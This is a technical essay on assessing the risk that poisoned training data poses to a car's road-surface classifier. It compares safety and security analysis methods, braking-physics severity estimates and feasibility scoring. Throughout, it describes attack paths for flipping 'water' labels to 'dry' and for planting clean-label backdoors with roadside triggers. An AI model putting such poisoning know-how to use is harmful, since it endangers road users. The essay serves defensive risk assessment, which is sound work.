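The analysts start with the item, which can be the same one as in HARA. They list its assets, meaning the things whose compromise could do damage. For each asset, they list the properties that need protection, usually confidentiality, integrity and availability. The classifier's parameters in the car are one asset, and the labelled dataset is another if the analysts look beyond the vehicle. Flipping labels damages the dataset's integrity but not its confidentiality or availability.

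Next the analysts describe damage scenarios, such as the car reaching the flooded dip at a speed suited to a dry road, losing its grip and injuring someone. They rate the impact of each scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy. The safety scale comes from HARA's severity classes. TARA also covers harms such as theft, so the analysts would rate the steering-column lock that fails to lock, which HARA leaves out.

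A threat scenario then connects an asset to the damage. Here, someone changes labels from "water" to "dry", which compromises the dataset's integrity and causes the trained classifier to misread the dip. The analysts work out attack paths, the sequences of actions that could cause this. In one path, the attacker steals an annotator's password and relabels 120 images. The manufacturer then uses those images in its next training run and sends the trained model to its cars. Another path starts with a bribed annotator, and a third with a public dataset that the manufacturer downloads.

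Analysts rate the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high, based on factors such as the time and expertise the attacker needs. They combine feasibility with impact into a risk value from 1 to 5, using a matrix or formula that the organisation can define. If several paths lead to the same result, it makes sense to use the rating of the easiest one.

Finally, the organisation decides whether to avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. Reducing the risk leads to a cybersecurity goal, such as "No single person can change the labels in the training set." Sharing or retaining it requires a written justification.

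A risk value of 5 is not equivalent to ASIL D because the two ratings use different factors. ISO/SAE International defines risk through feasibility and impact, without separate terms for how common the driving situation is or whether the driver can still brake. HARA includes both of those terms but does not consider how easy the attack is. A manufacturer that runs only one of these analyses on the poisoned classifier will miss part of the risk.

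### HARA and TARA on the same perception module

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) ran the two analyses side by side in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. The item they analysed is a camera-based perception module in a vehicle of at least SAE Level 3, the level at which the system drives and a person must be ready to take over. They looked for risks arising from five known limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, high demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness to manipulated inputs.

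The workflow has six steps. HARA and TARA share the first, which is the item definition. In the second, HARA examines functions and driving situations, while TARA identifies assets and the properties to protect. In the third, HARA identifies hazards and TARA identifies threat scenarios. The fourth and fifth steps rate and classify them, and the sixth turns the results into safety goals in HARA and risk treatment decisions in TARA.

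Pavlitska and colleagues list poisoning under lack of robustness in their threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). An attacker uploads manipulated images into a training dataset, and the network then behaves incorrectly in specific contexts. They rate both the feasibility and the risk as high, giving "easy injection" as the reason for the feasibility rating, and propose monitoring the integrity of the dataset to reduce the risk. Poisoning is the only one of the nine threats in their table with high feasibility. A sticker that makes the network see an empty road in place of a vehicle has only medium feasibility, because the attacker has to come close.

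The high risk rating depends less on the phrase "easy injection" than it seems to. Elsewhere in the same table, high impact and medium feasibility already give high risk. If an attack that makes a car miss a hazard has a high impact, lowering the feasibility of poisoning by one class would not change its risk rating. Five of the nine threats have this top rating, so the ranking would not help a manufacturer with money to fix only two of them decide which to fix.

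The table's claim of "easy injection" needs more support, because ISO/SAE 21434 assigns feasibility to an attack path and the table gives none. Uploading an image to an open collection may be easy, but the image must also get past the manufacturer's selection and labelling, and changing labels inside a private dataset requires access that an outsider does not have. The experiments on driving perception do not establish such a path. Parsons and Li, for example, altered only 16 lidar frames, but they already had access to the dataset.

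Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgment and do not come from incident data or several experts. This is common in qualitative risk analysis and is no reason to dismiss the study, but a "high" rating should not count as evidence that poisoning happens or succeeds often.

A more serious problem is the choice of assets. The researchers defined six assets but excluded three because the limitations of neural networks do not directly affect them. One of those three was the model update and training pipeline. This fits their purpose, because a network's lack of robustness does not damage the computers that train it, but the poisoning attack goes through that pipeline. The table therefore lists "DNN behavior" (the behaviour of the deep neural network) as the affected asset and prescribes a countermeasure for a dataset that the analysis left out.

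It is also unclear what dataset integrity monitoring would involve. If it means checksums that detect changes to a file after approval, it would catch an intruder who edits the labels later, but not a bribed annotator whose labels were wrong from the start. Comparing labels with images would catch the annotator, but not the clean-label attack in *Mirage*, where every label is correct. An analysis of the pipeline would have required specifying which of these attackers was meant.

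The HARA table has no row for poisoning. In principle it does not need one, because a HARA rating does not depend on the cause of the failure. But this table does mention causes. Its robustness row describes misclassification from crafted adversarial inputs, and the corresponding safety goal concerns manipulation "in sensor inputs or the environment". The puddle at the flooded dip is ordinary, and nobody has tampered with the sensor or the road, so a poisoned classifier could meet the safety goal completely and still report dry road.

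The row on generalisation does not cover the case either, because it concerns failure in unseen conditions. The poisoned classifier was trained on many examples of standing water and learned to misclassify them. A better row would describe only the vehicle's behaviour, for example "does not reduce speed before a surface with low grip". The TARA could then refer to that row for its damage scenario, and the two analyses would share a hazard as well as an item definition.

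### Failure modes of the training pipeline

HARA and TARA start from the vehicle and its functions. Analysts can instead start from the development process and look for places where an error can enter. Manufacturers already do this for factories with process failure mode and effects analysis (PFMEA). A team goes through a production process step by step, lists what could go wrong at each step, and rates each failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

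*The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to machine learning. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They divide the pipeline into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and list typical failures and countermeasures for each. They do not describe deliberate poisoning. The closest failure is a security breach while data enter the system, but the consequence they give is the exposure of sensitive data, with ethical and legal problems, and changing a label does not expose any data.

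Several of the countermeasures would nevertheless help in the running case:

| Pipeline step | Countermeasure | Effect on water labelled "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest data | Access controls and audit logs | Can show who changed the labels |
| Validate data | Schema check | None, because "dry" is a permitted label |
| Validate data | Replay samples through an offline model and compare | Finds flipped labels if the offline model is clean |
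| Train model | Cross-validation | Little, because every part of the data contains flipped labels |
| Analyse model | Several metrics and a confusion matrix | Shows water images classified as dry |
| Validate model | Independently collected and curated test set | Keeps the same false labels out of the test |

The importance of an independent test set is easy to underestimate. In the invented example of 100 water images, the poisoned model classified 38 as dry and 50 as water. Suppose the corrupt annotator also labelled the test set and marked 30 of those 38 images "dry". The evaluation would count these 30 as correct classifications of dry road. Only 70 images would remain in the water class, 8 of them classified as dry. The attack success rate would appear to be 11% instead of 38%, and source recall 71% instead of 50%, so the confusion matrix in the report would be misleading.

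The risk priority number works less well for attacks. A team can reasonably estimate how often blurred images or missing files will occur, since these turn up at a fairly steady rate. A deliberate attack may never have happened at the company, so the team would probably give it the lowest occurrence rating. To take invented ratings on the usual scales from 1 to 10, an attack with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detection 9 scores 90, while a routine labelling problem with ratings of 4, 7 and 5 scores 140 and is handled first. Multiplying the ratings tends to push rare and deadly failures down the list unless the team treats high severity separately.

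Schmitt and colleagues present a method and a template but leave worked examples to a later publication. It is therefore an open question whether a team using the template would notice an attack that nobody had suggested to them.

### Training stages as control loops

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Accidents can happen even when every component works, because someone or something gives the wrong command or acts on poor feedback. Analysts first define the accidents they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming back up, and look for unsafe control actions. They work out how each one could occur, then write safety requirements.

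Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. By their count, 29 modelled only the system in operation. The other two, both on autonomous vehicles, also modelled the development process and covered security as well as safety. The researchers object to modelling only operation because the cause of a learned model's failure may lie in its data or training, where an analysis of the finished vehicle cannot find it.

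DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. At each stage, developers issue commands, pass on data and receive feedback. DeepSTPA also divides the model into layers so that analysts can look for a cause inside the network.

The published case study covers an emergency braking system that learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards. The system has no labelled images, so the study does not test the method on flipped labels, but the approach carries over easily enough. In the running case, a data engineer controls the contents of the training set, and the main control action is to approve a batch of labels. STPA has four categories of unsafe control action, and each suggests a different way for the flipped labels to enter the training set.

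| Category | Unsafe control action in the running case |
|---|---|
| Someone does not give a command that safety requires | The engineer does not reject a batch with flipped labels |
| Someone gives a command that causes a hazard | The engineer approves the batch for training |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer starts training before the label audit has finished |
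| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The engineer ends the audit after a few images |

A competent engineer could approve the batch because a reasonable audit can find no errors. In the dataset of 6,000 images, an attacker relabelled 120 of the 1,000 water images as "dry". An engineer worried about water might audit the images labelled "water" and find all 880 correct. The 120 relabelled images are among the 1,120 labelled "dry", where they make up nearly 11%. A random sample of 50 from that group would contain about five of them. A sample of 50 from the whole dataset would contain one on average, and would miss them all about a third of the time.

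The resulting requirement is that, before training starts, someone who did not label the images must audit a sample from each harmless class for images that belong to a more dangerous class. The pipeline FMEA might lead to the same rule, but it gives only general advice to detect anomalies, without specifying which class to check. DeepSTPA comes closer to this requirement because it makes the analyst ask what the engineer saw before approving the batch.

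Inspecting the network's internals is less clearly useful here. A layer-by-layer analysis might show where the model stops distinguishing water from dry road, but not whether the cause was an attacker, a tired annotator or glare on wet asphalt. In all three cases, the remedy starts with the labels.

A backdoor is harder for both methods to find, since a clean-label backdoor would pass both the label audit and the confusion matrix on clean images. An analyst could add a control loop that checks where the images come from and rejects untraceable sources, but would have to suspect an attacker to think of it. The survey by Qi and colleagues lists a variant called STPA-Sec that analyses a system's vulnerability to external attacks. Combining it with the development loops of DeepSTPA would be a natural way to look for such a backdoor.

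## Severity: how much harm a chosen misclassification can do

HARA rates the severity of a hazardous event, which depends on the situation as well as on the wrong label. At walking pace in a car park, a car that does not slow down for standing water probably hurts nobody. The same is true on an empty, straight road where the car has no need to brake or steer. If traffic has stopped just beyond the flooded dip, the same wrong label can lead to a fatal crash.

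Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, sort driving conditions by whether they affect the sensors and whether they affect the harm. Their example of a condition that affects the harm but not the camera is road friction. Standing water affects both, because it changes the image and reduces grip. Errors on random images would mostly occur on good roads, where they do little damage, but a classifier poisoned to misread water makes its errors where the car has little grip.

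### Why the direction of the error matters

Misclassifying dry road as water mostly delays traffic, but it can also make a vehicle brake hard needlessly, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima list a rear-end collision as the hazard of such braking.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives some idea of how severe such collisions are. It sorts every contact that Waymo's automated cars had around Phoenix, over about 6.1 million miles, into the ISO 26262 severity classes. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and none of these was worse than S1. The Waymo car was standing still in most of them, so they are only a rough guide to collisions caused by sudden braking. The speed limits were no higher than 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), and a rear-end collision on a motorway could be much worse. Still, on comparable American roads, rear-end collisions make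 up 34% of human drivers' crashes but only 5% of the fatal ones.

How badly the opposite error, water read as dry, can hurt people depends mainly on the speed at which the car hits something.

### From a wrong label to an impact speed

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h towards stopped traffic, and water covers the road in between. The distance it needs to stop is

*v*² / (2*μg*)

where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *μ* is the friction coefficient, the largest braking force the tyres can produce as a fraction of the car's weight. With a coefficient of 0.7 the car needs about 56 m, and with 0.4 it needs about 98 m.

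A planner that receives the label "dry" can leave the braking until 56 m before the queue. Full braking removes kinetic energy in proportion to distance, so after 56 of the necessary 98 m the car has lost 57% of its energy and still has 43%. Speed goes with the square root of energy, which gives

impact speed = *v* × √(1 − *μ*(true) / *μ*(assumed)) = 100 × √(1 − 0.4/0.7) ≈ 65 km/h

The car may detect from wheel slip that the road is not dry, but by then it is already braking as hard as it can. With the correct label and 56 m of clear road, the planner would have kept the speed to about 76 km/h, and the car would have stopped in time.

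Both coefficients are fairly mild. *Time-Aware Gated Recurrent Unit Networks for Road Surface Friction Prediction* (2019) reports measured averages of 0.75 to 0.8 on roads free of ice and snow. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for simulating driving video in bad weather, uses 0.82 for dry asphalt, 0.60 for wet, 0.40 for rain of 15 mm an hour and 0.34 for flooded. If the planner assumes 0.82 and the road provides 0.34, the planner allows 48 m for braking where the car needs 116 m, and the impact speed rises to 77 km/h. The muSync-GS coefficients are nominal simulation settings, which the researchers did not check against measurements on wet roads.

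The formula also slightly underestimates braking distance. For a stop from 60 km/h in very heavy rain, it gives about 41 m, whereas the simulation in *muSync-GS* gives 46.7 m with the same friction. Most of the difference is probably because the simulated brakes take half a second to reach full force.

A flooded dip may be shorter than the braking distance. If only 20 of the 56 m are under water and the rest has the assumed friction coefficient of 0.7, the impact speed falls to 39 km/h. If aquaplaning instead reduces the coefficient to, say, 0.1 over the whole distance, the impact speed rises to 93 km/h and the car cannot steer. The friction formula in *muSync-GS* includes the depth of the water but not the speed of the car, so it cannot represent aquaplaning.

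### From impact speed to a severity class

Injury depends more on how much a collision changes a vehicle's speed than on the impact speed. Accident researchers call this change delta-v, and *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes it as the best measure of crash severity when there is no sophisticated crash-test equipment. A car that hits a stationary car of the same mass has a delta-v of about half its impact speed. If it hits a heavy lorry instead, its delta-v is close to the full impact speed.

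Czarnecki and Kuwajima take their limits for each severity class from a statistical model by Krampe and Junge (2020), which is based on real-world crash data. This follows the guidance in an earlier edition of SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), a recommended practice for rating the collision hazards of systems that control a vehicle's motion. The limits apply to belted people in the front seats of a car that hits another vehicle from behind. A delta-v of up to 19 km/h is S0, up to 28 is S1, up to 37 is S2, and anything higher is S3. Applied to the water case with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4, they give these ratings:

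| Speed before braking | Impact speed | Class if the car hits a heavy lorry | Class if it hits a similar car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20 km/h | S1 | S0 |
| 50 km/h | 33 km/h | S2 | S0 |
| 70 km/h | 46 km/h | S3 | S1 |
| 100 km/h | 65 km/h | S3 | S2 |

The same wrong label on the same water can thus fall into any of the four classes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima equate delta-v with impact speed, the cautious choice, which corresponds to the lorry column. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses a coarser rule that assigns S2 or S3 when the two road users' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h.

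Newer data point to less severe injuries. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, analysed German crashes involving 2,235 belted front-seat occupants of modern, well-rated cars, and added an estimate of the crashes in which nobody was hurt. The risk of an injury of grade 3 or higher reached 10% only at impact speeds of 70 to 75 km/h. ISO 26262 requires more than a 10% risk of such an injury for S2, so by these curves the collision at 65 km/h would be only S1 for people in such cars, two classes below the rating in the lorry column.

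This disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of cars. Lubbe and colleagues left out badly rated models because they wanted to set speed limits for a future in which nearly everyone drives a safe car, but the manufacturer of the poisoned car cannot choose what it hits. The curves also don't cover a driver who has broken down in the water and is standing beside the car, unprotected by its bodywork.

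S3 is still a reasonable rating for the running case, though the queue of cars is not the best argument for it. A stronger one is a car that aquaplanes into the opposite lane. If it meets a similar car head-on and both are doing 90 km/h, each has a delta-v of about 90 km/h. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives a rule of thumb by Joksch for the probability that a collision between two vehicles is fatal:

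*P* ≈ (delta-v / 31.74 m/s)⁴

For 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, this is 38%, far above the 10% risk of a grade 5 or 6 injury that defines S3.

A clean classifier would also be rated S3, because severity describes how bad the event is, not how often the model causes it. In the invented test of 100 water images, poisoning raised the number labelled as dry from 3 to 38, but any of the clean model's three errors could lead to the same head-on collision.

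### The label-distance metric

Engineers who want to compare two versions of a classifier need a number that they can calculate from test images. Liu and Papadimitratos propose one that takes the danger of each error into account. They number the six road-surface classes in order of hazard, from 1 for dry to 6 for ice, with water at 3. An image of class *i* that the model labels *j* then gets the weight

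*d*(*i*, *j*) = (e/2)^|*i* − *j*|

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718, so that e/2 is about 1.36. A correct label has a weight of 1. Water read as dry is two steps away and has a weight of 1.85. Ice read as dry is five steps away and has a weight of 4.64.

With *M*(*i*, *j*) again standing for the number of images of class *i* that the model labels *j*, the weighted accuracy is

Σ *M*(*i*, *i*) / Σ *d*(*i*, *j*) *M*(*i*, *j*)

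The numerator sums over the correct labels and the denominator over every pair of classes, so the score is 1 if all labels are correct. For the 100 water images alone, the clean model scores 80/109.6, or 73%, and the poisoned model scores 50/137.5, or 36%. Source recall on the same images falls only from 80% to 50%, so the weights make the attack more visible.

The idea behind the metric is sound, because ordinary accuracy counts ice read as dry and ice read as snow as equal mistakes. But the formula's most serious weakness is that it ignores the direction of the error. Water read as ice is three steps away and has a weight of 2.51, more than the 1.85 for water read as dry. A model that answers "ice" when it is unsure about a puddle therefore scores worse than one that answers "dry", although "ice" only makes the car slow down. Liu and Papadimitratos write in *FedTrident* that low scores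 indicate "more dangerous underestimations", but because the exponent uses an absolute value, a low score can just as well come from too much caution. An easy fix is to use the distance only when the label is less hazardous than the road, and to give every cautious error a weight of 1.

The base of e/2 has no connection with injuries. Liu and Papadimitratos justify it only by saying that a non-linear weight will "amplify" errors between distant classes, which any base above 1 does. With a base of 2, water read as dry would have a weight of 4 and ice read as dry a weight of 32.

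The braking calculation provides a check on the weights. In the following table, a car brakes from 100 km/h as if the road were dry. The friction coefficients come from *muSync-GS*, except for ice, which is assumed to be 0.10. The last column applies Joksch's rule with delta-v equal to the impact speed.

| Surface read as dry | Weight | Friction | Impact speed | Risk of a fatal collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
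| Wet | 1.36 | 0.60 | 52 km/h | 4% |
| Water | 1.85 | 0.34 | 77 km/h | 20% |
| Fresh snow | 2.51 | 0.24 | 84 km/h | 29% |
| Ice | 4.64 | 0.10 | 94 km/h | 45% |

The weights rank the road conditions in the same order as the risk but space them differently. From wet to water, the risk grows almost fivefold, while the weight grows by only about a third. Beyond water, the risk levels off because even a car that hardly brakes cannot arrive faster than 100 km/h, but the weights keep growing faster and faster. The percentages are rough, but the ratios between them would be the same for a lighter collision partner. For this scenario, the metric understates the difference between a damp road and a flooded one, which matters most in the running case.

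The weights also depend on the choice of classes. *RoadFormer* (2025) merges the two kinds of snow in the same road-surface dataset, which leaves five classes. Ice is then four steps from dry instead of five, so the weight for misclassifying ice as dry falls from 4.64 to 3.41, although the road is just as slippery. The order of the classes is also partly a matter of judgement. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) ranks snow as more hazardous than ice and calls its ranking an approximation.

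Finally, the metric averages over classes that the attack did not affect. Suppose the test set has 100 images in each of the six classes, and the other five classes score as well as water did before the attack. The overall weighted accuracy then falls only from 73% to 66%, even though it halves for water. If water makes up only 2% of the images, the overall score falls by less than one point. Averaging hides the attack in ordinary accuracy in the same way, and the remedy in both cases is to calculate the score separately for each true class.

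### What a measure tied to impact speed would need

Most of what a better measure needs is already available. For each pair of true and reported surfaces, an engineer can calculate the impact speed from the two friction coefficients, convert it into a delta-v for a chosen collision partner, and look up the injury risk. A cautious label gives an impact speed of zero in this calculation. The needless braking it may cause requires a separate calculation, with a following car as the collision partner.

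Under the assumptions of the last table, and with a heavy lorry standing exactly at the car's planned stopping point, labelling water "dry" carries a fatality risk of 20% and labelling it "wet" carries a risk of 11%. The clean model labels 3 of the 100 water images "dry" and 14 "wet", for an average risk of 2.1% per image. The poisoned model labels 38 "dry" and 9 "wet", for an average of 8.6%. By this measure, the attack makes the flooded road four times as dangerous. Most of the clean model's risk comes from labelling water "wet", an error that occurs without any poisoning.

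Such an average combines severity with the error rate, so it is useful for comparing models but cannot replace the S rating. It also treats each image as a separate approach to the water, whereas a real planner receives a sequence of labels. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example of how much the sequence matters, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 54 km/h should brake gently for 15 seconds. If errors interrupt the braking for less than 1.97 seconds in total, the car can still avoid a crash by braking harder. Interruptions of more than 3.57 seconds can lead to an S3 collision. A test set for the water case would therefore need video of whole approaches and the planner's rule for turning labels into speed.

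Above all, it would need measured friction. The dataset that Liu and Papadimitratos use records friction only as one of the six surface classes, so a thin film and a deep pool can both be labelled "water". Roadside weather stations do measure water depth, but a flooded dip can easily be deeper than some of their sensors can measure. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* reports a limit of 2 mm for one common optical sensor and 7 mm for an embedded one.

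## Exposure: how common the situation is and how feasible the attack

The S3 rating assumes that the car reaches the water too fast. How often that happens depends on how often cars meet standing water, whether someone has poisoned the classifier and, for a backdoor attack, how often the trigger is also present. In HARA, "exposure" means only how often cars meet standing water.

### How often cars meet standing water

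ISO 26262 lets analysts rate exposure by duration or by frequency. By duration, a situation is E2 if it takes up less than 1% of driving time and E3 if it takes up 1% to 10%. By frequency, it is E2 if most drivers meet it a few times a year and E3 if an average driver meets it once a month or more.

The two scales give different ratings for the flooded dip. Suppose a car is driven for 400 hours a year, meets 30 patches of standing water in that time, and takes five seconds to approach and cross each one. That is 150 seconds a year, or about 0.01% of driving time, so the situation is E2 at most by duration. By frequency it is E3, which raises the ASIL by one level. Frequency seems the better choice, because the classifier's error stays hidden until there is water ahead. E3 is a reasonable rating for the running case, although E2 might be right for a car sold only in a dry country.

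Neither scale includes the chance that the classifier is wrong, although ISO 26262's definition of risk seems to require it. The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), but *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that it estimates the probability only implicitly, through S, E and C. Analysts assume that the failure happens, and the ASIL then determines how much work developers must put into preventing it.

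HARA therefore cannot distinguish a poisoned classifier from a badly trained one. Suppose two classifiers each label 38 of 100 water images "dry", one because its developers collected too few pictures of puddles and the other because an annotator flipped labels. The car reaches the water too fast in both cases, so S, E, C and the resulting ASIL are the same. This is reasonable for rating the hazard, and it spares analysts from estimating a probability that nobody knows. But developers need to know the cause to choose a remedy, because more pictures of puddles would probably fix the first classifier, but not the second if the same annotator labels them.

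### When the attacker chooses the place

Exposure figures come from ordinary traffic, so they suit a failure only if it is no more likely in dangerous places than in harmless ones. In HARA, analysts explicitly make a related assumption when they examine an item, which is that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly, as *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) explains. They usually don't mention the assumption that failures are independent of the situation, because a corroded contact, for example, is no more likely to fail at a flooded bend than at any other wet spot.

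In an invented example, a manufacturer has 100,000 cars on the road, and each meets 30 patches of standing water a year, for a total of 3 million approaches. One approach in 10,000, or 300 a year, is at a place where a car at dry-road speed would probably crash. If a misreading lasts for the whole approach, the clean model, with an error rate of 3%, would misread 9 of those 300, and the poisoned model, with an error rate of 38%, would misread 114.

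Suppose the attacker has instead planted a backdoor and puts its trigger, a particular sign, beside one flooded bend during a storm. Twenty of the manufacturer's cars pass before someone closes the road, and the backdoor works on 90% of them.

| Attack | Misread approaches | Of these, at dangerous places |
|---|---|---|
| None, over a year | 90,000 | 9 |
| Flipped labels, over a year | 1,140,000 | 114 |
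| Backdoor, sign at one dangerous bend | 18 extra | 18 |
| Backdoor, sign at randomly chosen puddles | 18 extra | 0.002 |

By choosing the place, the attacker makes each misreading 10,000 times as likely to be dangerous. In general, let *a* be the chance that the classifier misreads a given approach, and let *h* be 1 if the place is dangerous and 0 if it is not. Averaged over all approaches,

mean(*a* × *h*) = mean(*a*) × mean(*h*) + covariance(*a*, *h*)

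An analyst who multiplies a failure rate by an exposure figure calculates only the first term on the right and leaves out the covariance. This is roughly correct for flipped labels, because the model misreads puddles wherever they are. The covariance may be slightly negative, since it is harder to make the model miss a deep, obvious flood than a thin film that the clean model only just recognised. An attacker could raise the covariance by flipping labels only on pictures of water on fast bends, but would have fewer pictures to work with. For the backdoor at the bend, the covariance accounts for nearly all the danger.

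Adding the trigger to the driving situation would be the wrong way to correct for this. At most 20 of the 100,000 cars ever meet standing water beside that sign, so the combination would be rated E1, two classes below E3. The ASIL would then fall by two levels even though the attack is more dangerous. Under ISO 26262, analysts should not describe situations in so much detail that the ASIL drops inappropriately. Rating exposure to standing water in general is better, but an E3 based on ordinary traffic still does not account for an attacker who chooses the location.

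How often the backdoor activates also depends partly on luck, because an object that resembles the trigger can set it off, as the rider in blue did in the experiment by Shuai and colleagues. If the attacker chooses a common object as the trigger, the backdoor will activate often without further effort, but test drivers are more likely to come across it. A rare object makes discovery less likely, but the attacker has to bring it to the road. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that poor stealth, cost and deployment effort can deter people from physical attacks that work well in tests. That study covers run-time attacks, but the same obstacles apply to someone putting up a sign beside a flooded road.

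### How TARA rates feasibility

TARA comes closer than HARA to estimating the chance that someone poisons the data, but it rates how easy an attack would be, not whether anyone will try it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for this rating but gives three examples in an annex. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the point values for the most detailed one, attack potential.

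| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding a weakness, then preparing and carrying out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | The skill the attacker needs | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | How secret the necessary information is | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
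| Window of opportunity | How easily the attacker gets access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | The tools the attacker needs | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The manufacturer in the running case might get its pictures from the web, from a labelling contractor and from its own cars, and each source allows a different attack. A stranger can post pictures of dry road that all contain the same odd object and wait for the manufacturer's software to collect them. If the manufacturer labels these pictures itself, the stranger cannot supply false labels and has to use a clean-label backdoor. An annotator at the contractor can mark water as dry. A car's owner can tamper with its computer so that it contributes false examples. The scores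 below are illustrative.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who posts pictures | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | High |
| Annotator at the contractor | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |
| Car owner who has to work out a method | 17 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 34 | Very low |
| Car owner who follows a published method | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | High |

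The annotator already has access through the job and needs no knowledge of machine learning, so the feasibility rating for this attack is fairly robust. The stranger's rating is too sensitive to a guess about preparation time. If preparation takes two months instead of one, the points for time rise from 4 to 17, the total becomes 26, and the feasibility drops from high to very low.

The car owner's rating depends on what other people have already published. Breier and Hou found the same effect for hardware attacks. An attack that disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses could get any of the four ratings, depending on the attacker and on public knowledge. They also note that analysts easily overlook owners, since people who attack their own cars seem to endanger only themselves. An owner who sends in false examples endangers everyone who drives with the resulting model. One car may contribute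 too little to change the model, though, and experiments on federated training usually assume that the attacker controls a share of the vehicles.

Another of the standard's example methods rates an attack only by how the attacker reaches the target. An attack over a network is rated high, and one that needs physical access is rated very low. The stranger and an annotator who works online would again get a high rating, but the car owner would get a very low one, even with published instructions and unlimited time. Two methods from the same annex can therefore give the same attack opposite ratings.

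The disagreement has little practical effect here, because analysts would normally use the rating of the easiest path, and the annotator's is already high. A manufacturer gains nothing by arguing about the car owner's rating until it has made the annotator's attack harder, for instance by requiring two people to agree on every label. Even then, the points might not reflect the improvement, because the attacker would have to recruit a second annotator and none of the five factors covers how many people an attack needs.

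Adding up the points is itself questionable. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort by experiment and concluded that no single value could express it. They planted a clean-label backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier by poisoning half of its training images. Training and attack together took 17 minutes on a desktop computer, and they counted 21 steps. These figures understate the effort for an outsider because they leave out the hardest part, which is getting access to half of the manufacturer's images.

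The measured damage is also ambiguous. Accuracy fell from 0.94 on the original data to 0.06 on the poisoned data, and average recall fell to 0.02. With 43 classes, that recall is about what a model would score by giving every picture the same label. If the test pictures contained the trigger, the attack succeeded almost completely, but if they were ordinary pictures, the model was useless and no manufacturer would have released it.

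### Disagreement about likelihood

People who consider poisoning easy mostly point to how little data it takes. Pavlitska and colleagues gave "easy injection" as the reason for their high feasibility rating, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites studies from 2017 and 2018 in which poisoned inputs, sometimes fewer than 50, caused targeted errors without much loss of overall performance. But in such experiments the researchers put the inputs into the training set themselves, so the results are weak evidence about how easily an outsider could insert them.

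Scoring schemes do not settle how feasible poisoning is. In *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) scored 42 threats to autonomous vehicles with DREAD, which averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. "Decision AI Model Poisoning" scored 3.8, tied for the highest, while "Machine learning tampering" scored 2.4, the lowest. The two entries may not describe quite the same attack, but they are similar enough for the gap to be worrying. They have the same ratings for damage and exploitability and differ only in reproducibility, affected users and discoverability, which are mostly guesses for poisoning.

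*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on access, from a survey of 271 people who work with AI across many industries. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said that the data were public, which suggests that injecting poisoned data is not easy. But many of those who kept their data closed had taken some of it from public sources. Only 47.1% of this group used no public data, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) also fine-tuned someone else's model, so they could inherit a backdoor even if their own data were clean.

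The survey also suggests that researchers assume attackers can alter more training data than is realistic. About two thirds of the 32 backdoor papers it considers altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but few respondents drew that large a share from public sources. The running case involves a smaller share, 2%. However, only 9.2% of the respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and the questions about third parties do not cover an annotator with a legitimate login.

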